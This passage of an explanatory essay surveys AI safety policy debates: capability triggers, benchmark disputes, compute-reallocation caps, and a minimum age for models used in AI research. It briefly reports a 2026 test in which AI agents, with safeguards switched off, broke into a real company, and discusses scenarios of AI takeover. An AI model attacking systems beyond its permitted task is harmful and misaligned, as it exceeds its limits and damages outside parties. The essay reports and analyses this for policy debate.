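- nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably share people's values, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned;
- today's AI should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres;
- developers should disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors;
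- governments need more technical expertise;
- a rapid, secret jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

The list doesn't include a capability trigger. The group's disagreement over benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, helps explain why. Both sides thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* treats some of those tests as important evidence of how soon AI will automate research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a superhuman score on a programming test doesn't show that AI can do a programmer's job. If a trigger used that score, both sides could predict when it would fire and still disagree about whether it meant anything.

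They do agree that nothing would be normal if, in the next decade, people developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything a top human expert can. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Both camps might accept that as a trigger point, but pessimists would consider it far too late. The group is working on measurements that could show earlier which future is coming, and these could eventually provide a trigger both sides respect.

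Optimists and pessimists can most easily agree on steps that don't depend on a test. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor say the AI safety community is right that governments spend too little on preventing disasters. They cite a 2019 report that estimated adequate pandemic preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, an amount most governments didn't spend. Better preparation would also help against an engineered virus, whether or not AI was involved.

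### Sceptics who want better evidence

Some optimists think the debate gives too much weight to guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI don't come from a validated method. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, which it can't provide if the forecaster can't explain the estimate. They compare these estimates to an unexplained prediction that aliens will probably land within ten years.

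This objection is strong against a trigger that fires because somebody puts the chance of extinction at 10%. It is weaker against one that fires when a model shows it can break into computers, because people can check that result, though somebody still has to decide how much of the ability is too much. The objection also partly applies when a developer acts only because it can't rule out danger.

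Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction. It cites the Manhattan Project as a better example of how to handle such a risk. In 1942, some of the project's scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

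Pessimists could use the same story. The scientists investigated the danger, and the people who wanted to run the test had an answer before they ran it. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for advanced AI. The example supports careful investigation, but it doesn't show that a developer should continue while the question is open.

Two longstanding sceptics of environmental doom made a more practical criticism in Breakthrough Journal. They argue that the frightening incidents of 2026 happened in tests designed to push models to their limits. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off standard safeguards, given the agents impossible tasks and kept them in a poorly secured test environment. The writers see no clear evidence that commercial models with reasonable safeguards are dangerously misaligned. They think the focus on extinction distracts from how governments, criminals and others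 could misuse AI.

If they are right, developers should be wary of triggers based on fears that an AI will turn against people. Triggers for weapons advice and hacking would still make sense, since the writers accept that people could do terrible damage with AI. But their explanation of the break-in is only partly reassuring, because the agents attacked a real company. A trigger that required better containment before such tests would have been useful whether the agents had goals of their own or were just repeating tricks that training had rewarded.

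### Pessimists who want limits now

Some pessimists have turned against capability triggers for the opposite reason. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. He thinks that even with this box, it would be a mistake to block only the releases it flagged. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expected.

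He also argues that a promise to stop later does little to persuade anyone else to stop. When a company slows down today, rivals and foreign governments can see what it gives up. If it only promises to stop once a model becomes dangerous, nobody knows when that will be, and by then there may be too little time left to negotiate. The rule could even encourage companies to keep their models out of public use and avoid tests in which the models might misbehave, so everyone else would know less about what AI can do.

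Karnofsky's compromise has a serious problem. A conditional promise appeals to optimists because they give up little at first, but for the same reason it does little to show rivals that the company is serious.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit that doesn't depend on finding a dangerous capability. Companies would have to disclose how they use their computing power, with independent auditors checking the figures, and then move some of it from capability research to customers and safety work. In one example, capability research starts with 64% of a company's computing power. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI abilities by about a year, though they think this probably isn't enough to prevent AI from taking over.

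An auditor can check a cap without deciding whether a model is dangerous, which avoids many of the arguments over tests. But it is much harder to persuade optimists to accept a cap. Cutting capability research from 64% to 15% would immediately remove about three-quarters of its computing power, even if no model ever became dangerous, so optimists could no longer expect the safeguard to require little more than testing.

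The timing isn't ideal for pessimists either. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that a constant cap adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is less valuable. It thought a limit on risk would be better if competent assessors could enforce it. Westover doesn't think the science of risk assessment is ready, and doesn't want to wait until it is. The project still supports some case-by-case decisions, though. Lifland wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, even though he expects its judgements to be contested, because he trusts companies' judgements even less.

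Pessimists also disagree about what to do without a global deal. According to thezvi in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but worries about campaigns for companies to stop alone and for their staff to quit. He fears that if no global deal follows, the remaining companies will have fewer people who care about safety. thezvi replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop. Someone with that view has little use for a trigger that lets development continue until a test fails.

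The AI Futures Project's minimum age for models used in AI research may have a better chance of satisfying both camps. The project points out that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself might accept a nine-month minimum because they expect it to make little difference. Like a waiting period, the rule slows research significantly only if newer models are much better at research than older ones.

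As with Karnofsky's commitment, optimists lose little if they are right, and pessimists get a stronger safeguard if the danger arrives. In this case, the two sides don't have to agree on a test first. But the rule covers only the use of AI in AI research. It would not stop a finished model from giving weapons advice, so a developer would still need a capability trigger for that.
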